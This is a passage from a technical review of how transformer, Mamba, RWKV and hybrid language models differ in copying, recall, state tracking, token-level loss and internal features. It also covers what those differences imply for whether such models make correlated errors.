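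$$2^b \ge V^L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad b \ge L \log_2 V$$

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a recurrent model with a $b$-bit state can correctly copy at most a share $2^b/V^L$ of all strings of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$. If the state is two bits too small to distinguish all these strings, the model can copy at most a quarter of them.

Copying 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 requires storing 15,600 bits, or 15.6 bits per token. Mamba-1.4B has room for far more. It has 48 layers, each with a state of 4,096 × 16 numbers (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*). At 16 bits each, these 3.1 million numbers hold 50 million bits, enough in principle for about 3.2 million random tokens.

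Real models fail long before this. In one test by Jelassi and colleagues, even Mamba-2.8B could not copy any string of length 300 whose words were in random order. Such a string contains fewer than 5,000 bits.

The bound proves that recurrent models must eventually fail, but it predicts poorly when they will, because it assumes that a model uses every bit of its state and reads it back perfectly. In practice, each update to Mamba's state weakens older details and mixes them together, and later layers have to recover exact tokens from the mixture. Training on ordinary text also does little to teach a model this skill, because the next word seldom depends on a long random string.

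### Copying and phone-book lookup

A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues show how a transformer with only two layers could copy text by lookup. It takes the last $n$ tokens it has written, finds them in the original and outputs the token that followed them there. The method can fail only if the same $n$ tokens occur twice in the original. For 300 random letters, the chance that any five-letter sequence occurs twice is below 0.8%.

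Trained transformers seem to use a similar method. When Jelassi and colleagues inserted repeated runs of tokens into the strings, a transformer trained to copy kept its accuracy for runs of up to four tokens and lost accuracy for runs of five or more. If pretrained models copy in the same way, transformers should make more mistakes where a text repeats itself, and Mamba where a text is long or hard to compress.

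Jelassi and colleagues also trained models of about 160 million parameters from scratch. Mamba needed roughly 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When the models were trained only on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than that, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. A 300-letter string contains about 1,400 bits, which would fit in Mamba's state, so the size of the state can't explain this gap.

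Their most relevant tests compared pretrained Pythia and Mamba models, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The copying test gave each model two copies of a passage of web text and the first word of a third copy, which the model had to complete. The smallest Pythia did far better than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words hurt both architectures, but Mamba more, which fits the idea that Mamba copes with natural text partly by compressing it.

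In the phone-book test, the prompt listed names with random phone numbers, gave two solved examples and asked for one person's number. Once the book had 70 or more entries, Pythia-410M again beat Mamba-2.8B. The digits in 70 phone numbers take about 2,300 bits to store, a tiny fraction of what Mamba's state could hold.

A difference in general ability can't explain these results, because Mamba predicts the Pile better than Pythia at every size. The gap also appears in a more natural task, answering SQuAD questions about a paragraph. The two 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's scores fell faster as paragraphs got longer. That comparison used only 50 questions per length, so its details are uncertain.

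### Eight billion parameters and the same data

Pythia's and Mamba's training recipes differ, but the phone-book gap also appeared between NVIDIA's matched 8-billion-parameter models in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. The transformer was almost always right on phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training sequences, while Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens.

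The state-space models' wrong answers often had several digits correct and in the right place. The NVIDIA researchers call this "fuzzy memory". Such mistakes come from how the model stores the prompt, so there is no reason to expect a transformer to make them just because it learned from the same documents.

Mamba-2's large early deficit on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, had a different cause. In the standard version, the prompt lists four options labelled A to D and the model answers with a letter. In the cloze version, the prompt gives the question without the options, and researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option. "Five-shot" means the prompt starts with five solved examples.

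| Model | Training tokens | Letters, no examples | Letters, five-shot | Cloze, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 38.3% | 46.3% | 39.2% |
| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 28.6% | 28.0% | 39.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 28.9% | 29.2% | 38.2% |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 45.7% | 50.1% | – |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 47.3% | 48.7% | – |
| Hybrid | 3.5 trillion | 51.5% | 53.6% | – |

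After 1.1 trillion tokens, the recurrent models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing a letter, yet they matched the transformer on the cloze version. They had evidently learned the answers but could not give them as letters. The NVIDIA researchers suggest that Mamba has difficulty connecting its information about each option to a single letter, which attention does easily.

The format can therefore change how similar two models' mistakes appear. Because the transformer scored 46.3% and Mamba-2 scored 29.2% on the lettered questions, their error consistency there could not exceed 0.65. On the cloze version, the limit would be 0.98. Readers of a study that used only lettered questions could mistake a difficulty with the format for a difference in the models' knowledge.

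The longer training nearly closed the MMLU gap but did not fix phone-book lookup. Mamba-2 also still gained less from solved examples, 1.5 points compared with the transformer's 4.4. The longer runs used larger batches and a learning rate three times as high, so the number of tokens was not the only change.

Adding a few attention layers fixed the lookup problem. Of the hybrid's 56 layers, four are attention layers, 24 are Mamba-2 layers and the other 28 process each token separately. The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. A version trained further on long sequences answered phone-book questions perfectly even when the book exceeded 150,000 tokens. The long-context hybrids still had difficulty with three tasks that required combining information from several documents.

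### Is the size of the state really the problem?

When NVIDIA's researchers named the person before showing the phone book, their recurrent models improved but still made mistakes on books shorter than 4,096 tokens. Knowing the name first, a model could ignore every other entry and store only ten digits, so these mistakes suggest that the fixed size of the state is not the whole problem.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, traced these mistakes to the gates that control what enters the state. They studied Codestral Mamba, a code-writing model, and NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phone books, even though the name at the start of the prompt already identified that entry.

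They then ran the model on the same phone book with and without the extra word. Copying only the ten digits' gate values from the run with the word into the run without it raised accuracy almost to the level of the run with the word. Copying them the other way removed the benefit. Multiplying the gates on those ten digits by a constant could raise accuracy to nearly 100% or reduce it to almost zero.

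The gates work, but they often act too early. Each layer computes its gate from its own representation of the current token. Without the extra word, that representation took nearly ten layers to show clearly that a digit belonged to the requested person, compared with one or two when the word was there. The gates took several more layers to reflect this. By then, some of the layers that matter most for storing the number had already made their updates.

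Mamba's training, and not only its design, may contribute to this failure. Jelassi and colleagues trained small Mamba models on a lookup task that gave the key first, and the models handled longer strings perfectly. The task used short random strings, so it was easier than finding a person in a long phone book. Still, the result suggests that different training data could reduce some failures that look purely architectural. Yarden and colleagues also suspect that ordinary training puts too much weight on nearby words.

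Newer recurrent designs may improve on these results, most of which date from 2024. *Mamba-3* (2026) introduced a more expressive state update and reports better language modelling than earlier recurrent designs. But Yarden and colleagues note that the only public Mamba-3 models are small research versions, which can't do the phone-book task reliably. Nobody knows yet whether a larger one could. Mamba-3's state still has a fixed size, so the memory bound applies to it too.

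### What does Mamba forget?

Mamba's failures on phone books show that it loses details, but not which details it loses in ordinary text. To find out, Hossain, Logan and colleagues used an auto-encoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an input and the other tries to rebuild it. The first network was a Mamba model trained on the Pile, which they left unchanged. After it read a text, a second Mamba model started from its final state and tried to reproduce the text. They trained a separate second model for each text length, from 4 to 256 tokens.

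The table gives the overlap between the original and rebuilt texts for the 130-million-parameter model, where 100 is a perfect score.

| Text | 4 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed text from the Pile | 98.6 | 66.6 |
| Mathematics problems from the Pile | 99.9 | 41.6 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 99.7 | 65.3 |
| Tweets in African American Vernacular English | 99.6 | 59.7 |
| Random number tokens | – | 0.5 |

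Length alone can't explain these losses, because the mathematics problems and the mixed text are equally long. In news articles, the small model omitted 50.8% of numbers, the highest rate for any part of speech, and 35.8% of organisation names, the highest rate for any type of name. These rates fell to 22.7% and 12.3% at 1.4 billion parameters. The model also lost the number of repetitions. When a text was one token repeated eight or more times, the second model usually wrote the right token but did not stop until it reached the 300-token limit.

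Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba forgets what was rare in its training data. In a sample of the Pile, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each determiner (a word such as "the") appeared about 16,000 times. Among parts of speech, the omission rate was highest for numbers and lowest for determiners.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. Each distinct punctuation mark appeared 584 times on average and each noun 30 times, yet the 1.4-billion-parameter model lost significantly more punctuation than nouns. For dialects, the researchers could not test the link because they had no tool to label dialect in the training data.

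Predictability may explain the pattern better. A phone number is hard to store because the surrounding text doesn't help predict its digits, however often each digit appears in training. The second model can also guess a predictable word that was not stored in the state, such as "States" after "the United", so some words that seem to be remembered may be guesses. Hossain and colleagues found more omissions in texts that were harder for Mamba to predict, which is consistent with this explanation. Having the second model rebuild texts from a blank state would show how much it can guess.

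Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to lose some information, and if frequency does matter, the training corpus influences what it loses. Pythia learned from the same rare numbers but keeps an entry for each one in the prompt, so it need not lose them. Two Mamba models trained on different corpora should both forget, but not always the same things. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. Hossain and colleagues studied only Mamba, so it is also unclear whether RWKV-4 loses the same kinds of words.

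### Following a sequence of swaps

Some tasks require very little memory but many steps in a fixed order. Suppose that a program has five variables and swaps their values.

| Step | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Swap a and c | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Swap c and e | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Swap a and b | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The variable e ends up as 1. If the first two swaps had been reversed, it would have ended up as 3. Researchers call this kind of task state tracking. A person needs to remember only five numbers, and one would expect a recurrent model to do well because it also updates a small state one step at a time.

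Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that Mamba has no such advantage over a transformer. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a factor that depends on the current token and then adds something new, but it never mixes the numbers with one another. For one number $h$, with factor $a_t$ and addition $b_t$ at step $t$, the result after $n$ steps is

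$$h_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(a_{j+1}\,a_{j+2}\cdots a_n\right) b_j$$

A computer can calculate all these products and their sum in parallel, in a fixed number of rounds regardless of the text's length. This makes Mamba fast to train, but it also means a Mamba layer does no more sequential work than an attention layer.

Transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, those solvable by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size, and Merrill and colleagues prove the same for Mamba. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, that class doesn't include tracking every possible sequence of rearrangements of five objects. A transformer or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers must then fail on some long sequences. Like Mamba, RWKV-4 gives each channel its own decay and doesn't mix channels as it updates, so the same argument should apply to it.

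Merrill and colleagues tested the prediction by training small models on random sequences of rearrangements. Both transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew longer. An older kind of recurrent network, which applies a nonlinear function at every update, needed only one layer at every length tested. Mamba often needed fewer layers than the transformer, so the two architectures have similar limits but don't reach them at exactly the same length.

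The models also needed extra layers for an easier set of rearrangements that is in TC⁰, so the theory doesn't explain all of their difficulty. Some of it may arise because the solution is hard to learn.

### How newer recurrent layers escape

A recurrent layer can track swaps if it mixes the numbers in its state. DeltaNet, a newer design, does this with the update

$$h_t = (I - \beta\,kk^\top)\,h_{t-1} + \dots$$

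where $I$ leaves the state unchanged, $k$ is a direction of length 1 computed from the current token, and the dots stand for new information. Take a state that holds the values (1, 3) and let $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The update turns the state into $(1+\beta,\ 3-\beta)$. With $\beta = 2$ the result is (3, 1), a perfect swap. With $\beta = 1$ it is (2, 2), and the layer can no longer tell which value was where.

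The original DeltaNet limits $\beta$ to between 0 and 1. *DeltaProduct* (2025) reports that raising the upper limit to 2 allows one layer to track any sequence of two-element swaps. Other state-tracking tasks can require more layers.

A similar restriction prevents Mamba from solving an even simpler task, parity, which is deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. A model could start with the number 1 and multiply it by −1 each time it reads a one, but Mamba's factors are always positive. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) reports that allowing negative factors enabled Mamba to solve parity. Parity lies inside TC⁰, so Mamba failed because of the range of its factors, not because of the deeper limit on sequential work.

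Claims about newer models need checking against the versions people use. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) gives a proof that RWKV-7 can track swaps of five elements, which RWKV-4 presumably can't. But the proof sets a constant in the update to 2, while the model uses 1, so the proof doesn't directly cover the model as built.

Tracking also becomes much harder when the text leaves some swaps uncertain. According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a recurrent state of four numbers is enough to track five elements when the swaps are known. If each swap happened only with some probability, an exact record requires a probability for each of the 120 possible arrangements.

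### Failing together without shared data

In Merrill and colleagues' experiment, models with different architectures failed on the same task. The training sequences were random and correctly labelled, so the models could not have learned a shared misconception from them. Replacing the corpus would not remove the limit, and two models trained on entirely separate text could still make highly correlated errors on tasks of this kind.

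If a transformer and a Mamba model both solve short sequences and fail on long ones, their error consistency will be high, but they would not necessarily give the same wrong answers. The hardest task in the experiment has 60 possible answers at each step, so two failing models that guess at random would agree on a wrong answer less than 2% of the time. Real models probably guess less evenly, and they could agree more often if, for example, both tended to repeat the last value mentioned. Merrill and colleagues report how many layers each architecture needed but not which wrong answers it gave.

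The hybrid that fixed phone-book lookup would not fix this problem, because a model that stacks a fixed number of attention and Mamba layers can still solve only problems in TC⁰. A hybrid would need a layer that can exceed this limit, such as DeltaNet with the wider range for $\beta$. Since transformers and Mamba share the limit, a transformer used to check Mamba's work should catch many wrong phone numbers but fewer mistakes in following a long series of swaps.

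These limits apply when a model must answer immediately. If it writes down all five values after every swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time, and the written list serves as its memory. Both architectures could then do much better, though a recurrent model would still have to copy each list correctly.

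## How much do the architectures differ on ordinary text?

Ordinary text contains few phone books or long chains of swaps, which expose the limits of each architecture. On books, news and code, a modern transformer and a matching hybrid differ in loss by only a few hundredths of a nat per token on average. Larger differences partly cancel in this average. Attention does best where a text repeats itself, and recurrent layers seem to do best on new content words, such as nouns and verbs.

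### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid that the Allen Institute for AI built to match its own transformer, Olmo 3 7B. In three quarters of the transformer's layers, each position can look back at only the last 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet, which adds a decay factor to DeltaNet's update and has the wider range of $\beta$ that lets a layer swap two stored values. Every fourth layer still uses attention. Each recurrent layer stores about 0.55 million numbers, roughly a fifteenth of what the layer it replaces can hold.

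The two models share a tokenizer and most of their training recipe, but several things besides the layers differ.

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Heads per layer | 32 | 30 |
| Pretraining text | 5.9 trillion tokens, in the mix for the 7B model | 5.5 trillion tokens, in an improved mix made for Olmo 3 32B |
| Learning rate | Falls in several separate stages | Falls along one smooth curve |
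| Second training stage (mid-training) | Original data | Lightly filtered data, batches twice as large |
| Method of extending the model to long texts | YaRN | DroPE |

Merrill and colleagues call this a "largely clean comparison", which seems fair for judging whether hybrids are worth building. The different data mix is a more serious flaw when explaining shared mistakes, because it may cause some of the difference between the models. The researchers did start a hybrid run on the 7B mix and saw similar trends early in training.

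The result in the last row of the table depends heavily on how the hybrid's context was extended. On RULER, a test of long prompts, the released hybrid scores 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scores 70.9. The released hybrid was extended with DroPE, which removes the model's explicit position signals. When the researchers used YaRN instead, the hybrid scored 76.9, so more than half of the 14-point gap depends on DroPE. Merrill and colleagues suspect that DroPE suits hybrids because recurrent layers already keep track of order. If so, part of DroPE's benefit would come from the architecture. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scores higher than the hybrid with either method.

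On held-out text from 11 collections, the hybrid's loss after pretraining is 2.14 nats per token and the transformer's is 2.17. This 0.03-nat difference means the hybrid gives the correct next token about 3% more probability on average. Mamba's lead over Pythia at 2.8 billion parameters was more than twice as large, but much of that probably came from the recipe.

The benchmark results are mixed. After pretraining, the hybrid led on mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) and on multiple-choice questions, but trailed on code (17.1 to 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 to 68.5). After mid-training, which used a small fraction of the amount of text used in pretraining, it led in all five areas, including code by 0.8 points. A gap of two or three points that reverses so easily is poor evidence that either architecture has a lasting strength or weakness.

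In a cleaner test with smaller models, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers and hybrids at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with identical data and optimizer settings. The models match in layers and width, so their parameter counts differ somewhat, but the researchers compared them at equal computation. At $10^{20}$ operations, the fitted curves give a loss of 2.71 for the hybrid and 2.78 for the transformer, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.10 for the difference. The better data mix therefore can't be the whole reason for the hybrid's lead. At $10^{22}$ operations, beyond the range of the runs, the projected lead is 0.04 and the interval includes zero.

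The type of recurrent layer matters too. At 1 billion parameters, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers predicted benchmark text slightly worse than the transformer did (0.698 bits per byte against 0.682, where lower is better), while a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers did better than both (0.669). Results for Olmo Hybrid may therefore not apply to hybrids in general.

### The loss gap at a single token

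These averages don't show which words the hybrid predicts better. To find out, Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, ran both released 7B models on the same text and compared them at every token. For token $i$, they define the paired loss gap as

$$\Delta_i = \ell_i^{T} - \ell_i^{H} = \ln\frac{p_i^{H}}{p_i^{T}}$$

where $p_i^T$ and $p_i^H$ are the probabilities that the transformer and the hybrid gave to the token that came next, and $\ell_i^T$ and $\ell_i^H$ are the matching losses. A positive gap favours the hybrid.

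For example, suppose in the sentence about Priya the transformer gives "umbrella" a probability of 10% and the hybrid gives it 12%. Their losses are 2.30 and 2.12 nats, so the gap is +0.18. At another word, the transformer might give 50% and the hybrid 45%, a gap of −0.11. The two gaps average only about 0.04, although the models differ by much more than that at each word.

The texts included old books, news, Wikipedia, scientific papers, Python programs, web pages and LaTeX documents, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. Li and Merrill labelled each token of prose by its part of speech and each token of code or markup by its role, then averaged the gaps for each label. The hybrid's average lead is 0.0384 nats (a probability ratio of 1.039) on content words, which are mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and 0.0238 nats (a ratio of 1.024) on function words, such as "the", "of" and "because".

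The hybrid's lead is 61% larger on content words, but that could be just because content words are harder to predict. If the hybrid cut the loss by the same 1.2% at every token, the gap would be 0.038 nats on words with an average loss of 3.2 nats and 0.024 nats on words with an average loss of 2.0 nats.

Li and Merrill dealt with this by fitting a regression to the gaps. It controls for each token's difficulty (the two models' average loss and the square of that average), its frequency, and its position in the word and in the sequence. It also controls for the source of the text, the distance back to the last occurrence of the same token, and whether the token completes a sequence of up to four tokens that has appeared before. After these adjustments, the hybrid's advantage is still larger than average on content words and smaller than average on function words.

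The hybrid's advantage is among the smallest on function words such as auxiliary verbs, pronouns and "to", but it is unusually large on "there", as in "there is a problem". Li and Merrill think this may be because the phrase introduces something new, so predicting "there" depends on what the text has established so far.

They also offer a mathematical reason for the difference, but it can't explain gaps this small. If the next word must come from a class of $V$ words, information from the earlier text can lower the loss by at most $\ln V$ beyond what knowing the class already achieves, so small classes leave less room for one architecture to beat another. The bound is correct, but even a class of four words allows an improvement of 1.39 nats, more than 30 times the hybrid's lead on content words.

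### Brackets and repeated passages

Opening and closing brackets look almost alike, but an opening bracket starts something new while a closing one completes something already visible. In all seven kinds of text, the hybrid's advantage was larger on opening brackets than on closing ones, and the difference was largest in prose.

The hybrid's advantage shrank most on repeated text. Suppose a news article mentions "the Lower Marsh Bus Company" twice. The second time, a model that has read "the Lower Marsh Bus" can predict "Company" by finding the earlier phrase and copying what followed. Li and Merrill looked at tokens that complete a repeated sequence of 1 to 16 tokens. At length one, this includes any token that has appeared before, such as every "the" after the first. Copying is a much better guide for longer sequences, and on those the hybrid's lead fell towards zero.

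A small gap is partly inevitable there. If both models give a copied word a probability of at least 99%, their losses can't differ by more than 0.01 nats. But in the regression, repetition still shifted the comparison in the transformer's favour after adjustment for difficulty, which suggests that ease of prediction is not the only cause. The estimates for the longest repeated sequences are uncertain because these sequences are rare and each one also contains shorter repeats.

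### Three artificial tests

Part-of-speech labels don't show what a model has to remember to predict a word. Li and Merrill therefore wrote prompts that put an important detail 32 to 1,024 tokens before the word being tested, with filler in between. The examples below imitate theirs.

| Test | Example | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun memory | Omar is the pilot and Elena is the nurse. After the filler, "The pilot said that" should continue with "he". | Hybrid |
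| Entity tracking | Mara has the red bike and Ines has the blue one. After the filler, the model must name the owner of the blue bike. | Hybrid |
| Structural closure | A bracket opens, and after the filler the model must close it. | Transformer |

All three tests require information from earlier in the prompt, so the length of the delay can't explain why different models do better on different tests. Li and Merrill think the recurrent layers help the hybrid keep track of the people, objects and relations in a text, which would also explain its larger lead on content words.

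The tests do not fully support that interpretation. In the entity test, nothing changes after the opening sentences, so a model only needs to look up who has the blue bike. A transformer should be able to do this with attention, and the theory of state tracking does not predict that it would fail. At intermediate distances, the transformer was right less than half the time on this two-way choice. A model that had forgotten the answer would be right about half the time, so a lower score suggests a bias, such as naming the person mentioned last. The prompts may have triggered a bias in Olmo 3 that has little to do with attention.

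The bracket test is hard to compare with the pronoun and entity tests because it is scored differently. In those two tests, the models choose between a correct and an incorrect word, whereas Li and Merrill measure only the probability of the closing bracket. A low probability may mean that the model predicted another word before the bracket, not that it failed to track which bracket is open.

An experiment by Merrill and colleagues also counts against exact state tracking, the ability that separates recurrent layers from transformers in theory, as the source of the hybrid's advantage. They restricted $\beta$ to the narrower range, which rules out swaps. Small hybrids tracked variables through 128 updates with 36% accuracy under this restriction and 100% without it. Yet the restriction made no real difference to how well 1-billion-parameter hybrids predicted benchmark text (0.667 bits per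 byte with it, 0.669 without). Recurrent layers may still help with ordinary text in some looser way.

### Equal averages from opposite strengths

The Olmo comparison also has the capability problem. The hybrid is the better model overall, and perhaps any better model improves most on hard content words and least on repeated phrases that both models already predict well. Comparing Olmo 3 with a slightly stronger transformer would show whether the same pattern appears without a change of architecture.

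A set of smaller models largely avoids the problem. Li and Merrill compared three 1-billion-parameter models, all trained on the same data mix with the same training budget: a transformer, a hybrid with one attention layer in four, and a purely recurrent model made of Gated DeltaNet layers. They measured loss on all tokens, on tokens that complete a repeated five-token sequence, and on content words that don't complete a repeat of two to four tokens. The content words came from the ten parts of speech on which the 7B hybrid had shown the largest advantage.

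| Tokens | Transformer and recurrent model | Transformer and hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| All | About equal, especially late in training | Hybrid better by at most 0.06 nats |
| Content words, not copied | Recurrent model better | Hybrid better by at most 0.12 nats |
| Repeated five-token sequences | Recurrent model worse by 0.10 to 0.20 nats | Both much better than the recurrent model |

The transformer and the recurrent model have about the same overall loss, so a difference in general ability can't explain why one is better at copying and the other at new content words. This is the best evidence from ordinary text that architecture changes which predictions a model gets wrong. The choice of word classes somewhat favours the hybrid, because Li and Merrill picked those on which the larger hybrid had done well. That choice doesn't directly favour the purely recurrent model, and it doesn't affect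 the result for repeated sequences.

The two differences can cancel, so that the models look interchangeable if only the overall loss is reported. Suppose 10% of tokens complete a repeated sequence and the recurrent model's loss on them is 0.15 nats higher. If its loss on the other 90% is just 0.017 nats lower, the averages are about equal, since 0.1 × 0.15 ≈ 0.9 × 0.017.

Even on repeated sequences, an average loss gap of 0.15 nats could arise in different ways. The recurrent model might give every repeated word about 14% less probability than the transformer does, which would rarely change its top choice. Or it might match the transformer on 95% of repeated words and give the other 5% a twentieth of the probability that the transformer does, which would mean losing some names and phrases outright. The recurrent model's difficulties with phone books make the second explanation more plausible,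 but the averages can't confirm it.

### Recalling word pairs on the Pile

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found the same weakness in models trained on the Pile. It compared attention with gated convolutions, a group in which it includes RWKV-4. A convolution mixes earlier tokens using weights that depend on how far back each token is, not on which token it is. A gate then multiplies the result by numbers computed from the input. The models in the main comparisons had up to about 360 million parameters, and each was trained on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order.

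Arora and colleagues looked for tokens that a model could predict by recalling a pair from earlier in the text, a skill known as associative recall. For example, if a document mentions "Priya Raman" and later repeats "Priya", the earlier mention helps the model predict "Raman". To exclude pairs that a model might have learned in training, they counted only those that appeared at most 1,250 times in the training text. The tokens they counted make up 6.4% of the Pile.

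The next table gives perplexities for the larger models (lower is better). The last column gives the share of each model's deficit against attention that Arora and colleagues attribute to recall.

| Model | Recalled pairs | Other tokens | All tokens | Share due to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 360 million | 1.98 | 10.62 | 9.44 | – |
| RWKV-4, 351 million | 3.82 | 10.51 | 9.79 | 100% |
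| Hyena, 358 million | 3.83 | 10.75 | 10.07 | 98.2% |
| H3, 357 million | 4.81 | 11.00 | 10.38 | 65.8% |
| Convolution without gates, 360 million | 13.27 | 13.12 | 13.13 | 40.5% |

They calculate the share as

$$\text{share} = \min\left(\frac{p_R\,g_R}{g},\ 1\right)$$

where $g$ is the gap in average loss between a model and attention, $g_R$ is the gap on recalled pairs and $p_R$ is the fraction of tokens in such pairs. For RWKV-4, $g_R$ is 0.66 nats, so recall adds about 0.042 nats to its average loss. Its whole deficit is only 0.036 nats. The true ratio is thus above 100%, and the formula hides this by capping it. RWKV-4 makes up the difference by being slightly better than attention on all other tokens, despite having slightly fewer parameters.

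The study's best-known figure is that recall explains 82% of the gap on average, but this depends heavily on which models are included. At the two sizes in the main results, about 160 and 360 million parameters, the average is 92% for the three gated designs and 79% with the ungated convolution included. Recall accounts for the entire deficit of RWKV-4, the only one of the three main Pile architectures besides the transformer in that comparison. The study didn't test Mamba, whose gates let the input control what the state keeps, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to it.

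Arora and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the architecture. They took a simple gated-convolution model and added attention to three of its layers, but only at tokens that had already appeared in the text. Its perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the transformer's 9.44. When they applied attention at random tokens instead, perplexity rose to 12.94. This is stronger evidence than the percentages because adding the missing ability removed most of the gap.

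Extra parameters did not make up for the lack of attention. After training on 50 billion tokens, a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.43 on recalled pairs, compared with 2.41 for a transformer with 70 million.

The type of text can change which architecture has the lower perplexity. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design, after training both on the same corpora. The transformers had lower average perplexity on test text from those corpora, 47.13 against 53.56, but the LSTMs had lower perplexity on the sentences of BLiMP, a grammar test. One possible reason is that BLiMP's short, isolated sentences contain few earlier phrases to recall.

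### Could the models still make the same mistakes?

All these results are averages, and an average gap doesn't determine how closely two models agree word by word. If their losses have the same standard deviation, $\sigma$, and correlate at $r$, the standard deviation of the paired gap is

$$\sigma_\Delta = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

This formula doesn't include the average gap, so every row of the table is compatible with an average gap of 0.03 nats, like the one between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. The table again assumes a $\sigma$ of 3 nats.

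| Correlation | Typical gap at one token | Ratio of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.42 nats | 1.5 |
| 0.93 | 1.12 nats | 3.1 |
| 0.80 | 1.90 nats | 6.7 |

Neither Li and Merrill nor Arora and colleagues report the correlation or the spread of the gaps. The closest available figure is the 0.93 or more that Michaelov and colleagues found across architectures, but they used small models early in training and tested them on single sentences, which contain little to recall.

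The patterns by type of word are real but would explain very little of this disagreement. The hybrid's lead on content words differs from its lead on function words by 0.0146 nats. If half of all words are content words and the models correlate at 0.99, that difference would account for about 0.03% of the variation in the gaps, and for even less at lower correlations. If repeated phrases made up 10% of the text, the recurrent model's weakness on them would account for about 1%. The rest could come from architectural differences that these categories miss, but it could equally come from the random seed, the order of the text or the data mix.

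The released Olmo models are enough to measure the correlation, since Li and Merrill's method already computes both models' loss on every token. It would be worth calculating the correlation separately for repeated phrases and for all other text, with a seed baseline for each.

A hybrid probably adds less variety than a purely recurrent model when paired with a transformer, because its few attention layers let it copy nearly as well as a transformer.

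## Do they rely on the same internal features?

Models that make the same predictions don't necessarily work alike, and why they agree probably affects how widely they agree. If Pythia and Mamba both predict "umbrella" only because they have learned similar word statistics, their predictions could easily differ on an unusually worded text. If both instead represent the umbrella as something Priya owned and left behind, they should keep agreeing in a wider range of texts. The studies below don't test this inference directly.

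### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

After each layer, a language model holds a vector for every token. In both Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, this is a list of 768 numbers. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, and the fifth number in one model has no particular relation to the fifth in the other. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, made the two models comparable with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features:

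$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $x$ is the model's vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. Training brings the sum $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while penalising feature activity, so only a few of a layer's 24,576 features are active at any token. For example, one feature might be active only at the word "in" when it introduces a place.

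Wang and colleagues ran Pythia and Mamba on the same million tokens of web text and recorded the activity of every feature. For each of Pythia's roughly 295,000 features, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it. The best match among so many candidates will correlate somewhat by chance, so they repeated the search with random features. They also repeated it with a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, and with a second set of autoencoders for the original Pythia.

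| Where the best match comes from | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia, second set of autoencoders | 0.806 |
| Pythia with a different seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random features, equally many and equally sparse | Almost always below 0.196 |

Most comparisons of the models' outputs lack a seed baseline like the one in the second row. Changing the seed lowers the average by 0.081, and also changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.044. If we take 0.196 as the chance level, Mamba's features match Pythia's about 92% as well as another Pythia's do.

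The effect of architecture could be smaller than 0.044, because Mamba's training recipe also differs from Pythia's. It could also be larger, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gave the search twice as many candidates, and extra candidates can only raise the best correlation. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) avoided that advantage in the first version of *Towards Universality* by searching Pythia for matches to Mamba's features. They found even higher correlations, but they attribute this mainly to Mamba having a larger share of simple features.

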